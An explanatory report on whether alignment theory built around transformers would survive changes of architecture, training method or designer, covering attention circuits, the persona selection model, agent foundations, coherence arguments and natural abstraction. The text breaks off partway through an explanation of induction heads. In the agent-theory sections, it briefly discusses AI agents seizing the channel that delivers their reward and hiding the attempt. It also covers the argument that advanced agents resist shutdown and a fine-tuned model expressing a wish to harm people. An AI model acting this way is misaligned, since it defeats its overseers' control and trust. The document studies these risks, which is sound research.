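# Would Alignment Theory Built for Transformers Survive a Change of AI Paradigm?

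## What is transformer-specific alignment theory, and what counts as a paradigm shift?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Much recent alignment theory is about large language models, which developers train to predict text and then adjust to behave as assistants. Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that process a sequence in layers and use a mechanism called attention to move information between positions in the sequence. Transformer-specific theory is alignment theory that assumes this architecture or the usual way of training large language models.

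Grace Kind (2025) pointed out in *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* that monitoring a model's written reasoning will not work on a model that does not use natural language, and that current techniques for interpreting a network's internals might not apply outside transformers. How serious these problems are for a theory depends on what it assumes about the systems it describes.

### How a transformer works

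A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how a transformer processes them. An embedding turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a series of blocks, each containing an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately. Finally, an unembedding turns the vector at each position into a score for every possible next token.

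Each layer takes a linear projection of the current vector as its input and adds its output to that vector. The residual stream at each position is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. In large models it can have tens of thousands of dimensions, so different layers can use different parts of it to pass information along. A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

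Only attention moves information between positions. An attention layer contains several heads, which run in parallel. At position $t$, a head computes a query vector $q_t$, and for every position $i$ up to $t$ it computes a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. Its result is an average of the values, weighted by how well each key matches the query:

$$o_t = \frac{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})\, v_i}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

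Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. After one more matrix multiplication, the head adds the result to the residual stream at position $t$. Every position can therefore use information directly from every earlier one. However, computation grows with the square of the length of the text, which is the main reason developers look for substitutes for attention.

### How developers train a language model

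Training starts with pretraining, in which the network predicts the next token across an enormous body of text. An algorithm called gradient descent changes the network's weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) in small steps that reduce the error. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) stressed how much this simple objective requires. To continue a story in which a man writes a lukewarm reference for a colleague because he wants the same job, a network has to model what both people want and know.

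Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers fine-tune it on dialogues in which the assistant answers well. They also apply reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and makes high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a math problem is right. Reinforcement learning has also trained recent models to write out a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that precedes an answer.

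### What a theory can assume

Alignment theories differ in how much of this they take for granted. From narrow to broad, a theory can assume that the system is:

1. A member of one model family. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the company Anthropic, a message in which a user tosses a coin. Heads meant a question about dice, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water. The message broke off before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The preference held up over 50 variants, while the base model gave roughly even odds. This is a measurement of one model.

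2. A transformer. Elhage and colleagues showed that a transformer with a single attention layer and no MLPs amounts to a table of which token tends to follow which, plus a set of "skip-trigrams", patterns in which an earlier token changes the odds of what follows the present one. The derivation works because every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so that the whole computation expands into a sum of separate paths.

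3. A pretrained language model. According to the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, a network learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Their account explains why fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it express a wish to harm people: someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in general. Attention plays no part in the argument, but a training corpus full of characters does.

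4. A network trained by gradient descent. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that a mathematical "mechanics" of learning is emerging, with laws that hold across architectures. In one result they cite, two image generators, one a transformer and the other a convolutional network, produced nearly identical images from the same random noise.

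5. A learner that searches. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines the current paradigm by the scaling of computation and data, by learning and search as the ways to use them, and by algorithmic innovation. Search here means spending computation on generating and comparing candidate moves or answers. From learning and search alone, its authors infer that developers will need an accurate signal of whether an action is good or bad, even once the system outperforms its overseers. They propose to get it by having AI systems help people judge.

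6. An agent. Agent foundations, a research programme that seeks mathematical accounts of agency, often works with an idealized agent that chooses whichever action $a$ maximizes expected utility, $\sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$, where $o$ ranges over possible outcomes. One of its problems is whether such an agent would let its operators switch it off. How anyone built the agent does not enter into it.

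These levels are not strictly nested. A state-space model such as Mamba can go through ordinary pretraining, but it is not a transformer, because it carries a fixed-size state forward instead of attending to all earlier positions. The algebra of Elhage and colleagues holds even for an untrained transformer with random weights. The list is therefore a rough guide to how much a theory depends on present practice.

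### Robustness against tractability

Assumptions make research tractable. Elhage and colleagues got their cleanest results by studying models with no MLPs and at most two layers. GPT-3, the large model they used for comparison, has MLPs and 96 layers. They called leaving out the MLPs a major weakness of their work, but they could have proved much less if they had included them.

Each assumption added to a theory lets researchers prove or measure more, but it also adds a way for the theory to become irrelevant. A theory that needs both A and B can never be more likely to apply than one that needs only A. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance that the first transformative systems will be networks trained by gradient descent and, if so, a 50% chance that they will be transformers. A theory that needs both then has a 45% chance of applying, compared with 90% for a theory that needs only the first.

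The broadest theory is not necessarily the safest choice. A theorem about expected-utility maximizers does little to help a developer choose training data. It can also fail to apply, since a future system might well be a neural network that is poorly described as maximizing any utility function.

The DeepMind authors openly accept the risk because they consider it infeasible to plan against severe harms without a basic model of how developers will build AI. They describe two ways their model could be wrong. If progress within the current paradigm stalls, their plans become less relevant, but much of the danger also goes away. If a new paradigm replaces the current one, many of the plans will no longer be appropriate, and they expect to have to rethink their approach fundamentally. The second case is the one that matters for alignment theory, because the danger remains after the theory stops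 applying.

### Three kinds of shift

In this report, a paradigm shift is a change in architecture, training method or designer large enough to remove an assumption that a theory depends on. Whether a change counts therefore depends on the theory. Replacing attention, for example, would be a paradigm shift for the theory of attention heads but not for the theory of expected-utility maximizers, which doesn't assume that a system uses attention.

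Simon and colleagues split a deep learning system into architecture, data, task (the objective) and learning rule. An architecture shift changes the first of these, and a shift in training method changes one or more of the others. A third kind of shift changes the designer, who isn't on their list because the designer is whoever chooses all four components. Each kind of shift can happen without the other two.

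Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, changed the architecture of models that were already trained. They took transformers from the Qwen3 family and replaced attention in chosen layers with linear attention, which compresses everything earlier in the text into a matrix $S$ of fixed size:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t^{\top} v_t, \qquad o_t = q_t S_t$$

They then trained the altered model to reproduce the original's output probabilities, and finished with ordinary next-token prediction on longer texts. Choosing which layers to keep took between 0.72 and 3.57 hours of GPU time for models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The converted model works differently inside but has learned to make the same predictions, so a theory about the characters a model simulates has a fair chance of still applying. A theory about what a particular attention head does no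 longer applies if that head was in a layer that lost its attention.

A change of training method has the opposite effect. Marks and colleagues point to networks that reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go through reinforcement learning from random starting weights, without human games. Such a network has never learned any characters for post-training to select from. If someone trained a transformer this way, the algebra of attention heads would still hold, but the persona selection model would not apply.

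So far, AI systems have only partly replaced people as the designers of AI. The Kimi team at the Chinese company Moonshot reported that an early version of its model Kimi K3 did most of the team's kernel optimization (tuning the low-level programs that run on the chips) late in development (Kimi, 2026). An AI system can do such work, or even run a whole training process, and still produce an ordinary transformer, but we can no longer assume that people made the design choices and know why they made them. The DeepMind authors expect that, for the foreseeable future, AI systems will do AI research much as human researchers do. They leave the risks of a system that edits its own weights to later work.

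The three shifts are logically independent, but they could still tend to occur together. An AI designer could try far more architectures and training methods than a human team, so a change of designer may well change both. The DeepMind authors count changes to the software around a model, such as the tools it can call, as part of the current paradigm.

### Grading a shift by its common ancestor

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander (2026) judges the size of a shift by which common ancestor a future general AI would share with today's models. He arranges the discoveries behind today's models as an evolutionary tree: neural networks in the 1950s, the multilayer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer and the language model in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and chain of thought in 2024. On his reading, the AI researcher Yann LeCun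 thinks the first general AIs may fall within deep learning but will not be language models, which puts the split between 2010 and 2017. Gary Marcus, another critic of language models, expects a combination of deep learning with something else.

The date of the split indicates which assumptions are at risk. If the split comes after 2017, theory about transformers still has something to describe, though theory about how post-training shapes an assistant may not. If it comes between 2010 and 2017, the transformer is gone but gradient descent remains. If it comes before 2010, only theories of search or of agency could be left.

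One weakness of the tree is that it puts architectures and training methods on a single line. A state-space model pretrained on text, tuned on human feedback and taught to write a chain of thought would share the discoveries of 2022 and 2024 with today's chatbots, but not the transformer of 2017. AI systems routinely recombine in this way, which biological species seldom do. It is therefore better to ask Alexander's question twice, once about the architecture and once about the training.

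### The blurred border

Developers have already begun to replace full attention in some of their models' layers. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) lists several families of these hybrid models. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 uses three linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer, so its largest listed version has full attention in 15 of 60 layers. The 8-billion-parameter version of Nemotron-H has 24 Mamba layers and 4 attention layers.

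Kimi K3 departs further from the standard transformer. According to Sebastian Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, 69 of the model's 93 layers use linear attention, and the other 24 use a fuller form of attention. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, keeps the 69 linear layers but limits the other 24 to attending to at most 2,048 selected positions at a time. K3 also changes the residual stream. Its layers draw selectively on the outputs of earlier layers, whereas a standard transformer adds them all up equally, so even the textbook definition of the residual stream needs amending for this model.

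The change is not universal. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on the language model Mellum 2, states that every hybrid the developers tested was substantially slower on short texts than a pure-attention model of the same size. They attribute much of the gap to immature software and plan to try hybrids again in later versions.

Whether Kimi K3 is a transformer therefore depends partly on how we define the word. It is more useful to check whether each of a theory's assumptions holds in the part of the model that the theory describes. For example, the formula for full attention describes 15 layers of the largest Qwen3.5 but not the other 45.

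### Findings, methods and questions

Even when an assumption fails, part of the research may last. Claims that alignment work will or will not "transfer" often don't distinguish between its findings, methods and questions, though some of these can last much longer than others.

The coin-toss experiment contains all three. The finding is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose "heads" 88% of the time, which might not hold even for the next Claude model. The method is to stop a text before a random event and compare the probabilities the model gives to the outcomes. Researchers can use it on any model that continues text, including one without attention, but not on a system that controls a robot and produces no text. The question is whether training a system for one role changes its behaviour outside that role, and researchers could ask this about the robot system too.

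Questions tend to outlast methods, and methods tend to outlast findings, but there are exceptions. The question "Which character did post-training select?" doesn't apply to a system that had no pretraining. Findings sometimes carry over to architectures nobody had in mind, though only an experiment can establish whether they do. A developer deciding whether to release a new kind of system is helped by knowing the right question, but much more by having a method that still answers it.

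## Why was agent theory expected to outlast any architecture, and has it?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, set out its agenda for agent foundations in 2014, three years before the transformer appeared. MIRI said it would develop basic concepts and theory because people knew little about how smarter-than-human systems would be designed or implemented. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) looked for problems that "almost any sufficiently advanced AI system" would face. They expected solutions to help whether such systems arrived in ten years or in a hundred.

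The rise of large language models has since put that expectation to a first test, because nobody wrote the agenda with them in mind.

### Choosing problems without knowing the design

Soares and Fallenstein chose problems by four criteria. A problem had to be tractable, meaning concrete enough for people to make progress before anyone had a working design. It had to be uncrowded, which ruled out program verification because that field, though essential, already had an active research community. It had to focus on making systems aligned rather than more capable. Finally, it had to be a problem that people could not safely hand over to AI systems. Computer vision fails this criterion because a capable automated engineer could improve it even if its own vision started out poor. Designing agents that tolerate their programmers' mistakes passes because an AI system with a motive to deceive its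 programmers is a poor choice for that work.

They used these criteria to choose six topics. Four concern reliable reasoning: how an agent should model a world it is part of, how it should make decisions, how it should treat mathematical statements it has not had time to prove, and how it can trust agents more intelligent than itself (Vingean reflection). The other two are tolerating human error and specifying values.

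They defended starting with theory by an analogy with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas in chess nothing forces the next move and nobody knows the opponent's reply. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution, in which a program draws a tree of every possible continuation, marks each final position as a win, a draw or a loss, and works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best branch. No computer can do this for the whole game. With about 30 legal moves per turn, six moves by each side already give $30^{12}$ continuations, or about $5 \times 10^{17}$. But the tree defines what a practical program has to approximate, and without it a programmer would struggle to justify confidence in any shortcut.

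Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do for general intelligence what Shannon did for chess. They distinguished between understanding exactly what problem a system should solve and understanding why a particular practical system can be expected to solve it. They wrote that the second kind of understanding must wait until practical systems exist. Their agenda therefore offered only the part of a safety case that researchers could work on before then.

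One of their examples shows why they expected such problems to recur in very different systems. Researchers used a genetic algorithm, which breeds designs by mutation and selection, to design an oscillator. The resulting circuit instead used the tracks of its circuit board as a radio, picking up oscillating signals from nearby computers. The algorithm involved no neural network, but developers of any system that searches hard for high scores have to worry about such solutions.

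### How a theorem avoids assuming an architecture

Agent theory is general because it describes an agent only through its preferences. The standard argument that those preferences must have a certain structure is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent with less than it started with.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 for any swap to something it prefers. It starts with A and $10.

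| Trade offered | Preference that makes the agent accept | Holding afterwards | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| C for A, plus $1 | C over A | C | $9 |
| B for C, plus $1 | B over C | B | $8 |
| A for B, plus $1 | A over B | A | $7 |

The agent has A again but has lost $3, and after two more rounds it has $1. No utility function could describe its preferences, because the numbers would have to satisfy $u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A)$, which is impossible.

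An agent that foresaw all three offers might refuse the first, so philosophers look for money pumps that work even on an agent that knows every offer in advance. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses such pumps to defend all four axioms of expected utility theory, though with a weaker claim for continuity than for the other three.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem starts from the axioms directly. It concerns lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with probabilities attached. Write $X \succ Y$ when the agent strictly prefers lottery $X$ to $Y$, and $X \succsim Y$ when it finds $X$ at least as good. The axioms are:

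1. Completeness. For any $X$ and $Y$, $X \succsim Y$ or $Y \succsim X$.
2. Transitivity. If $X \succsim Y$ and $Y \succsim Z$, then $X \succsim Z$.
3. Independence. If $X \succ Y$, then mixing both with the same third lottery preserves the preference: $pX + (1-p)Z \succ pY + (1-p)Z$ for every $Z$ and every $p$ strictly between 0 and 1.
4. Continuity. If $X \succ Y \succ Z$, then some mixture of $X$ and $Z$ is better than $Y$, and some other mixture of them is worse.

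An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a function $u$ that gives each outcome $o$ a number such that

$$X \succsim Y \iff \sum_o P_X(o)\,u(o) \ge \sum_o P_Y(o)\,u(o).$$

The agent then chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility. The proof constructs $u$ from the agent's choices. We assign the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. By continuity, any outcome in between is as good to the agent as some gamble on those two. If that gamble has a 70% chance of the best outcome, the outcome's utility is 0.7. The other axioms let us replace outcomes with their equivalent gambles inside larger lotteries, so an even chance of this outcome or the worst one has a utility of 0.35.

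Neither the axioms nor the conclusion involves layers, training data or computation. The theorem covers any transformer, state-space model, bacterium or company whose preferences satisfy the axioms. A change of architecture cannot refute a result like this, but it can change whether a system's preferences satisfy the axioms.

### From the theorem to a forecast

Predicting what advanced AI systems will be like takes more than the theorem, so researchers have used what they call coherence arguments. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) reconstructs the usual version: unless an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility, it is liable to choose strategies that leave it worse off by its own standards; sufficiently advanced agents will not do that, so they will be expected-utility maximizers. Researchers often add that such agents will probably seek resources and resist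 being switched off.

Thornley objects that no theorem establishes the opening premise. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about losing strategies, and money-pump arguments depend on assumptions of their own. He mainly disputes completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still has none when a dollar is added to the egg. If the agent were indifferent, the extra dollar would make it prefer the egg. It therefore has a gap in its preferences, which completeness forbids.

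A trader can try to exploit the gap by getting the agent to swap the egg and a dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone, which leaves it a dollar poorer. But the agent's preferences don't force it to accept both trades, and Thornley describes a policy that protects it, which is never to choose anything strictly worse than an option it has already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that has given up the egg and the dollar refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. If the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows what offers are coming and can reason backwards from them, the policy makes it immune to every money pump of this type and never requires it to act against a preference. A highly capable agent could therefore avoid exploitation without being an expected-utility maximizer. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem still holds, but there is one less reason to expect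 it to describe future AI.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection, which applies even if every axiom holds. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* argues that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximizing a utility function does not make a system goal-directed. The first premise is easy to prove. For any fixed rule for acting, such as "twitch and do nothing else", a utility function can assign 1 to every history in which the agent has always followed the rule and 0 to every other history. Following the rule then earns the maximum possible utility. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* concludes that coherence is consistent with any history of behaviour.

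The money pump has the same weakness. Losing $3 in a circle of trades is bad for an agent only if it cares about what it ends up with. An agent that valued the trading itself could willingly make the same trades. To get a prediction, we have to restrict what the utility function depends on, for example to the final state of the world.

The replies try to justify such a restriction. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues for a pressure towards goal-directedness that need not amount to a logical guarantee, which is a weaker conclusion than the one Shah attacked. Others argue that the theorem was only meant to identify the right mathematical model for agents we already take to be goal-directed. One can also require the utility function to be short. The three-word goal "win at chess" explains thousands of moves, whereas the utility function that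 makes twitching optimal just restates the twitching rule and so explains nothing.

The most concrete reply is that when developers reward a system for results, strategies that go round in circles score badly, so training tends to remove them. This is a plausible reason to expect AI systems to have preferences about outcomes, though whether reinforcement learning has this effect is partly an experimental question. But the reply relies on a premise about how people train AI systems, and agent theory was supposed to do without such premises. The prediction that advanced AI will pursue outcomes depends heavily on this premise, so it is less durable than the theorem.

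### What trained networks may lack

Philosophers dealt with the gap between ideal and real agents long before AI researchers did. In *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*, Elliott notes that the standard theorem lets us represent a person as maximizing expected utility if her preferences conform to the axioms. He develops a theorem for agents who often violate them. We have at least as much reason to doubt that a language model conforms to the axioms as that a person does. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a consistent preference in the coin-toss experiment, but only between one pair of outcomes, and the axioms cover every pair of lotteries.

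Soares and Fallenstein knew that idealized agents leave out features of real systems. They started from Solomonoff induction, in which an agent makes predictions by considering every environment that a computer program could generate and giving more weight to simpler ones. The method assumes that the agent is outside its environment and receives information through a single channel. A real AI system runs on hardware that is part of the world it models, and they listed the lack of a corresponding theory for such systems as an open problem.

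They also used idealized agents to find flaws in proposed goals. One well-known measure of intelligence scores an agent by the reward it observes across many environments. They argued that agents that score well would tend to seize control of the channel that delivers the reward, and that punishing them for trying would mostly give them a motive to hide it. The argument assumes a capable maximizer of observed reward, whether or not it is a transformer. A developer can take the warning seriously without knowing whether a given network fits that description, but needs to know this to rely on the argument as a forecast.

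The agenda also contained assumptions about design that are easier to see in hindsight. In *The Plan* (2021), the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that MIRI's researchers mostly asked how to build an AI with provable properties, and that this shaped their models. They studied agents that choose actions by proving theorems about them, and treated an agent that copies itself as one proof system reasoning about another. Nobody trying to understand how a bacterium makes decisions would start with such models. Wentworth suggested that a general theory of self-copying agents should also serve as a simple model of evolution, so researchers could check it against real organisms.

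The theory of proof-based agents doesn't depend on attention, but it applies only to a system that represents its reasoning in formal logic. More broadly, Soares and Fallenstein wanted to find "an agent architecture" that would reliably pursue its objectives. Such an architecture is most useful to someone who designs the agent's reasoning directly, as early chess programmers did with their search trees. Developers of neural networks instead let gradient descent find the reasoning. Soares has since predicted that the first minds people make will be messy collections of interconnected parts, with no separate component that holds the goal. A theory of clean designs can at best describe what such a system lacks.

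### Why MIRI changed course

MIRI made agent foundations its main focus in 2013, moved to a more engineering-heavy programme in 2017, and by the end of 2020 judged that the newer programme had largely failed. In January 2024 it announced that policy and communications would come before research. MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* explains that the organization had come to think alignment research very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and in a late 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median estimate was nine years until artificial general intelligence. Politicians and the public were also more receptive to warnings than MIRI had assumed.

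MIRI's Agent Foundations team left that June to work independently. According to MIRI (2024), Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had grown more pessimistic that this type of work would yield "significant results within the relevant timeframes".

This is weaker evidence against agent theory than it may seem. MIRI doubted that the work would finish in time, but did not conclude that transformers had made the theory false or irrelevant. It had similar doubts about all technical alignment research, including research on existing models. In December 2024 MIRI still supported some alignment research, but thought extinction extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier development. Lisa Thiergart, then on MIRI's staff, recorded her dissent in the strategy update. She wanted research to stay central and thought experience from agent foundations could help produce theoretical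 frameworks for regulation. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee speaking personally called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and credited it with ideas that have become basic to discussions of agency.

MIRI's decision exposes a gap in the original case for the theory. Soares and Fallenstein expected solutions to be useful in ten years or in a hundred, but that only helps if the solutions exist when somebody needs them. A half-finished theory that doesn't depend on architecture is protected from becoming obsolete, but that doesn't help anyone finish it sooner.

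### Insensitivity and bottlenecks

Wentworth later wrote a postmortem of the alignment field, accusing most researchers of working on what was easy and avoiding the hard problems. A critic replied that the theorists were the ones avoiding reality. The critic said their work, including Wentworth's, looked just as it would have if nobody had invented language models trained with reinforcement learning, which almost certainly made it useless for the first really powerful systems. The critic also argued that for every mathematical model that captures the essence of a complicated system, a vast number of similar-looking ones do not, and that researchers can only tell them apart by testing them against data.

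The critic had described the same property that Soares and Fallenstein presented as an advantage. A theory that ignores the details of today's systems can't become obsolete when they change, but researchers also can't use what they learn from those systems to improve it. Whether that matters depends on what the theory is for. A defender in the same discussion pointed out that we need to know what deception would look like inside a model before we can tell whether it is deceiving us. Activity associated with deception might only mean that the model is representing somebody else's lie. Measuring activations more precisely won't settle that conceptual question, but researchers may still need to study models to answer it.

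In *The Plan*, Wentworth gave himself a better than even chance of solving alignment in time, with a median estimate of perhaps 10 to 15 years until artificial general intelligence. He saw basic confusions about agency as the bottleneck and wanted to resolve them first, because an approximation that works for one class of neural networks might not apply to future architectures. One example is modularity, the tendency of trained or evolved systems to consist of fairly separate parts. Researchers could train many networks, measure how modular each one is and fit a curve to the results, but the curve would stop working when an engineer tried something far outside the range of the data. If they understood why modularity arises, they could check whether the same conditions held in a new kind of system.

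The 2023 version of *The Plan* adds a rule for choosing problems, which is to list many different routes to the goal and work on the obstacles that appear on most of them. An obstacle shared by many foreseen routes is more likely than others to appear on a route nobody foresaw. Wentworth reports one case where the rule seems to have worked. He stopped regarding human values as the direct target for alignment, but as he explained in *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets*, his research priorities hardly changed because the new route had roughly the same bottlenecks.

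The example is limited because it involved a change of alignment strategy, not of AI paradigm, and because Wentworth was judging his own agenda. The rule also depends on how varied the routes are. If one person draws up all of them, they may share an obstacle only because they share that person's assumptions. Still, this argument is better than an appeal to generality alone because it gives a reason to expect the work to be needed as well as true.

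### Natural abstraction

Wentworth chose abstraction as his bottleneck. He asks which structures in an environment a wide variety of trained or evolved systems would come to represent. Soares and Fallenstein had encountered a version of this problem. Suppose we want an AI to produce diamond, which we define by its atomic structure, but the AI's model of the world is a computer program with no obvious representation of atoms. We would have to find the part of the model that represents diamond. If very different systems form the same concepts, a method for finding those concepts could outlast any one architecture.

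Wentworth's standard example, repeated in the 2025 update to *The Plan*, is a gas in a box. Every collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their speeds. Soon the only initial information that still helps an observer make predictions is what the gas conserves: its total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. This is as true for a superintelligence as for a person, because it is a fact about the gas. His Telephone Theorem is the more general result that information must be approximately conserved to travel far in space or time.

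His more recent work, with David Lorell, concerns "natural latents". A natural latent is a summary of a system that meets two conditions. It mediates between the system's parts, so that anyone who knows the summary learns nothing more about one part from another. It is also redundant, so that one can work it out from any of several parts. In the simplest exact case, a short argument shows why this pair of conditions is powerful:

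- Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of a system, and let $\Lambda$ be a summary that mediates between them. Given $\Lambda$, the two parts are independent.
- Let $M$ be any fact that one can work out from $X_1$ alone and also from $X_2$ alone.
- Given $\Lambda$, the value of $M$ computed from $X_1$ must be independent of the value computed from $X_2$. But these are the same value, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant.
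- So $\Lambda$ determines $M$.

If two observers each have a summary that meets both conditions, each summary determines the other, so the two summaries contain the same information even if they encode it differently. The argument does not depend on how either observer works.

As with expected utility, the result depends on its premises. It applies to observers that use natural latents, and a network might do well in training without forming one. Human values may be an especially hard case. A reader of the 2025 update objected that concepts such as love and humour may depend on the architecture of the mind that has them, so an AI with a different kind of mind might not find them natural. Another compared the programme to guessing a general law from a few toy cases. The gas example does little to address either worry, because nobody doubts that energy is a fact about the gas.

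Wentworth plans to approach the problem by studying both physical systems and neural networks. He considers the first approach better developed. The second trains networks with different architectures on the same kind of data and looks for representations they share. This makes natural abstraction easier to test experimentally than most agent theory, because comparing different networks' representations provides direct evidence about it.

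Progress has been slower than he hoped. In 2021 he expected the field to have a clear set of questions and tools within about five years. Four years later, the update describes natural latents as arguably the only rigorous foothold so far and the search for the next one as wide open. The theory identifies which information has to pass between parts of a system, but gives little guidance on how a mind would represent that information or how to derive laws relating the high-level quantities. But very few people have worked on the programme. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a 2025 survey of AI safety research, estimates the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers. With so few people, slow progress is weak evidence about whether the approach can succeed.

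### Mathematics or science?

Alex Altair, who leads an agent foundations group called Dovetail, is more skeptical of experiments. In *Agent foundations* (2025), he describes his field as not quite mathematics and not quite science, because it studies a real phenomenon, agents, by proving theorems. It uses theorems because he takes agency to be independent of what an agent is made of. He can't experiment on powerful agents, since they don't exist and would be too dangerous to create for the purpose. He thinks existing models don't display the phenomenon that interests him, and in his view the field lacks understanding rather than data.

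He models agent theory on the theory of computation. In 1936, Alan Turing worked out what computers can and cannot do, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic one. Researchers later developed much of the theory of quantum computing before the machines existed. Computability theory has survived the move from vacuum tubes to transistors to modern chips, so if agency turns out to be similar, its theory should survive the replacement of transformers.

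Altair's critics doubt this will happen. In a long reply to his essay, one critic points out that researchers do have agents to study: people, who are generally intelligent and sometimes act like agents, and AI models, which are easy to query. If a theory explains nothing about either, we have little reason to trust it about the first artificial general intelligence, which may well resemble them more than it resembles an ideal agent. Computation may also be one of the few intuitive ideas that happen to have a simple formal definition. Another commenter answered that many basic scientific concepts, from Galileo's relativity of motion to the Turing machine, came from thinking rather than experiments. The critic replied that physicists kept such ideas only after experiments had corrected or confirmed them.

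Altair concedes that he and his colleagues are not yet sure which mathematical object an agent is. Turing's definition of computation earned its authority partly because other people's very different definitions proved equivalent to it. Until agent foundations has a definition with comparable support, nobody can be confident that the object it describes independently of architecture is also the one we are worried about. That seems a good reason to test candidate definitions on the imperfect agents available, even for someone who expects the final theory to rest on proofs. Wentworth does something similar when he checks his mathematics against ordinary physical systems. The argument over whether agent foundations needs such testing has continued into 2026, with one essay in Fernand0's series *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations* entitled "'AF needs empirical grounding' is a meaningless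 valley of compromise".

### Staying true and staying useful

The case for agent theory conflates two claims that need different support. One is that the theory remains true under any paradigm. This is correct for the theorems, but it is a weak claim, because each theorem has the form "if a system meets these conditions, then…". If a system doesn't meet the conditions, the theorem is still true but doesn't apply to it.

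The other claim is that the theory remains useful, which depends on being able to tell whether a particular system meets its conditions. To apply the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to a chatbot, a developer would have to offer it many choices in many wordings, look for cycles and gaps in its preferences, and check whether those preferences concern outcomes or something else. To use a natural latent, a researcher would have to find it in the network's activations. The choice experiments would work on any system that can answer questions, but finding latents might require new tools for each architecture.

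So far, agent theory's questions have proved more useful than its theorems. It is worth asking whether a transformer will seize control of its own reward, or whether its concepts match ours, even though Soares and Fallenstein posed such problems without transformers in mind. Developers have made much less progress on methods for using an agent theorem to draw conclusions about a trained network. Drawing such conclusions still requires examining the network's internals or experimenting on it, and then relying on findings that could depend on its architecture.

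## Does the theory of attention circuits apply to models without attention?

An attention circuit is a group of attention heads that together carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers look for circuits in the hope of explaining a model's harmful behaviour by its internal workings, and perhaps of predicting that behaviour before anyone observes it. Few parts of alignment research depend more on architecture, because the theory's equations describe attention itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such work, still lists transfer beyond transformers among the open problems.

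### Two circuits in every head

Elhage and colleagues split the work of an attention head into two parts. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. The learned matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ turn it into the head's queries, keys and values, and $W_O$ is the final multiplication before the result joins the stream. Leaving out the scaling factor, the head's output at position $t$ is

$$\text{head}(x)_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\, W_O W_V\, x_i, \qquad a_{t,i} = \operatorname{softmax}_i\!\left(x_t^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_i\right)$$

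where the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1.

The four matrices appear only as two products. The first, $W_Q^{\top} W_K$, is called the QK circuit and determines how strongly position $t$ attends to position $i$. The second, $W_O W_V$, is called the OV circuit and determines what the head copies from position $i$. In a model with one attention layer and no MLPs, we can multiply each product by the embedding and unembedding matrices to get a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. With about 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries, but each has a plain meaning.

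The tables also explain some mistakes. A head that makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at" must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, because neither table covers all three words. The QK table relates "keep" to "in" or "at", and the OV table relates "keep" to "mind" and "bay".

### An induction head, step by step

With two attention layers, heads can work together. Elhage and colleagues found that small models mainly use this to build induction heads, which continue a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose the text is "red kite over red". The model should predict "kite", and it gets there in three steps:

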